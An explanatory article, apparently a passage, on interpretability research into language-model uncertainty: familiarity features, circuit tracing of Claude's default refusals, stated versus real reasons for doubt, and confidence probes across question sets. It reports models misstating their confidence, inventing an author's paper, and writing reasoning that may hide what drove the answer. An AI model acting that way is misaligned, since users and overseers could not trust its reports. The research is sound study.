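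Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, one feature responded to "Yellow Submarine" and another to "Turquoise Submarine". The same features showed this pattern for all four kinds of name.

The researchers then strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller model, which made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. These changes were about twice the size of the usual activations at that point in the model, so they show what the features can do more clearly than how much they do in normal use. The features only slightly affected the model's reply when the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew a name.

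*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, introduced a way to follow such signals through a whole computation. The method replaces parts of the model with a more interpretable approximation and maps how features in it affect one another. Anthropic's researchers applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model seems to refuse by default. Features for "can't answer" are active for any question, and features for known names suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude answers "basketball" because his name suppresses the refusal. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't suppress it, so Claude apologises. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, Claude named a sport apparently at random.

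The account is incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and the other interventions worked only when they were much stronger than the features' normal activity.

### Is familiarity the evidence a person would use?

A person asked which sport Michael Batkin plays would probably also say she had never heard of him. For such questions, the model's reason for doubt closely matches a human one.

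The match fails when the name is familiar but the answer is not. When researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. The known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made Claude decline to answer. A person who knew of Karpathy but couldn't recall any of his papers would be unsure because no title came to mind, whereas these features respond to the subject of the question.

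An easy question about an obscure person would be just as informative. Someone who had never heard of Michael Batkin could still say which sport "the tennis player Michael Batkin" plays. Researchers could combine famous and obscure names with easy and hard facts and ask both people and a model how sure they are. If the model's confidence depended on how famous the name was, while people's depended on how easy the fact was, familiarity would be a poor substitute for the evidence people use. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names only by what the model knew, so their results don't show whether people would doubt the same questions.

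Models also seem to judge possible answers one at a time. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) measured Qwen3-8B's confidence in several competing answers to the same question and added up the results. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%, but it often did, and it tended to be higher for questions the model got wrong. For example, a model might consider each of three authors 60% likely to have written a book. A person who noticed that three names seemed equally plausible would take that as a reason for doubt.

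Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that is active before the model answers and helps predict mistakes. It distinguishes a randomly chosen right answer from a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In ordinary text, the feature responds to statements such as one saying that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The model may therefore use related signals for its own ignorance and for descriptions of what other people don't know. If so, a signal learned from the language of uncertainty can help predict errors, and a low content-over-confidence ratio need not mean that a model's confidence is uninformative about whether it is right.

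### Are a model's stated reasons for doubt the real ones?

A model can also explain why it is unsure. When researchers asked Claude for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it had no reliable information about a specific paper and could not name one without checking. Tracing suggested that Claude was unsure because the name was unfamiliar. The reply roughly matches that cause, but it would have fit equally well if Claude had recognised the name and hesitated between two papers.

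Models often misreport even how uncertain they are. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a test that compares how decisive a model's wording is with how consistently it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. If six of ten replies agree, the wording should convey about 60% confidence. A perfect match scores 1, and wording unrelated to the model's actual confidence scores 0.5. Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

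Reasons are harder to check. In the fact-checking tests, whether a model's explanation mentioned a word had little to do with how much the word had changed its entropy. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, examined the reasoning that models write before they answer. They first identify which of the written steps are enough to justify the answer. They then measure how much the remaining steps still affect it:

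hidden dependence = I(Y; R | q, S),

where Y is the answer, q the question, S the supporting steps and R the rest. I, the mutual information, measures how much R still reduces uncertainty about Y once q and S are known. Suppose a model adds up three prices and gives the total. If an early remark that "the answer is probably 40" still affects the total, the sum does not fully account for the answer.

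On mathematical problems and questions that require several facts, answers with more hidden dependence were consistently more uncertain, but hidden dependence was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. A model's written reasoning may therefore be least complete when the model is unsure, which is when a user would most want to know its reasons.

However, part of this link may follow from the definition of hidden dependence, which can't exceed the uncertainty that remains once the question and supporting steps are known. If the question and those steps already make the answer certain, the other steps can't change it. An uncertain answer leaves more room for hidden dependence, even if the model's reasoning is no less honest.

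A stated reason for doubt is easier to test if it names something researchers can change. If a model writes that it is unsure because a question doesn't specify the year, researchers can add the year and check whether the model's answers become more consistent. They should also test a change the model didn't mention, such as replacing an obscure name with a famous one. If the answers become more consistent only when the name changes, the missing year wasn't the real reason for the model's doubt, even though it was plausible.

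### Do confidence signals hold on new questions?

Stated confidence can be informative on one set of questions and nearly useless on another. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) tested how much it adds to a confidence score based on the course of a model's reasoning. For a Claude model, adding stated confidence made the score 11 percentage points better at ranking right answers above wrong ones on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, but only 0.6 points better on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. When the model was asked for its confidence repeatedly, its ratings also varied about six times as much on GPQA as on MMLU-Pro.

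Internal signals vary too. Researchers usually measure them with a probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's activations. As with the brain scans from Lausanne, they can apply an old probe unchanged to new data or fit a new one. The table compares the two approaches using AUROC, the share of pairs the probe ranks correctly (0.5 is chance). In the first two rows, from *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), the probes predict the outcome of a model's check of its own answer. In the last row, from *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), they predict whether an answer is correct.

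| Probe fitted to | Applied to | Old probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| TriviaQA | MNLI | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | Science, common sense and fact-checking | 0.39–0.66 | 0.61–0.96 |

The new probes usually work well, so the models do have a signal on each set of questions. The old probes often miss it because they rely on the wrong features. When the researchers fitted one probe to several question sets together, its results on a further set improved for all five chat models they tested, by 23 to 42 percentage points for three of them. For two older GPT-2 models, the gains were only 0.3 and 3.7 points. In the chat models, different kinds of question therefore seem to share part of the signal, but a probe fitted to one kind also picks up features specific to that kind.

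Results carry over more reliably between similar questions. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes work reasonably well on new questions from the same field but not consistently in other fields. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), a signal found using trivia questions, measured before the model answered, also predicted correct answers on other question sets, except GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The components that Zhao and colleagues linked to overconfidence overlapped by at least 80% between question sets, but all three sets tested factual knowledge.

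Familiarity could explain some of these failures. A trivia answer that a model has often seen with the question is probably right, but recognising a name is little help with the maths problems, which require a calculation. On TruthfulQA, many of the familiar answers are popular misconceptions. A probe that learned from TruthfulQA to distrust familiar claims would do worse than chance on ordinary science questions, as some of the old probes did. To test this, researchers could check whether the known-name features, or a similar measure of how familiar a whole claim is, predict right answers on trivia and wrong ones on TruthfulQA.
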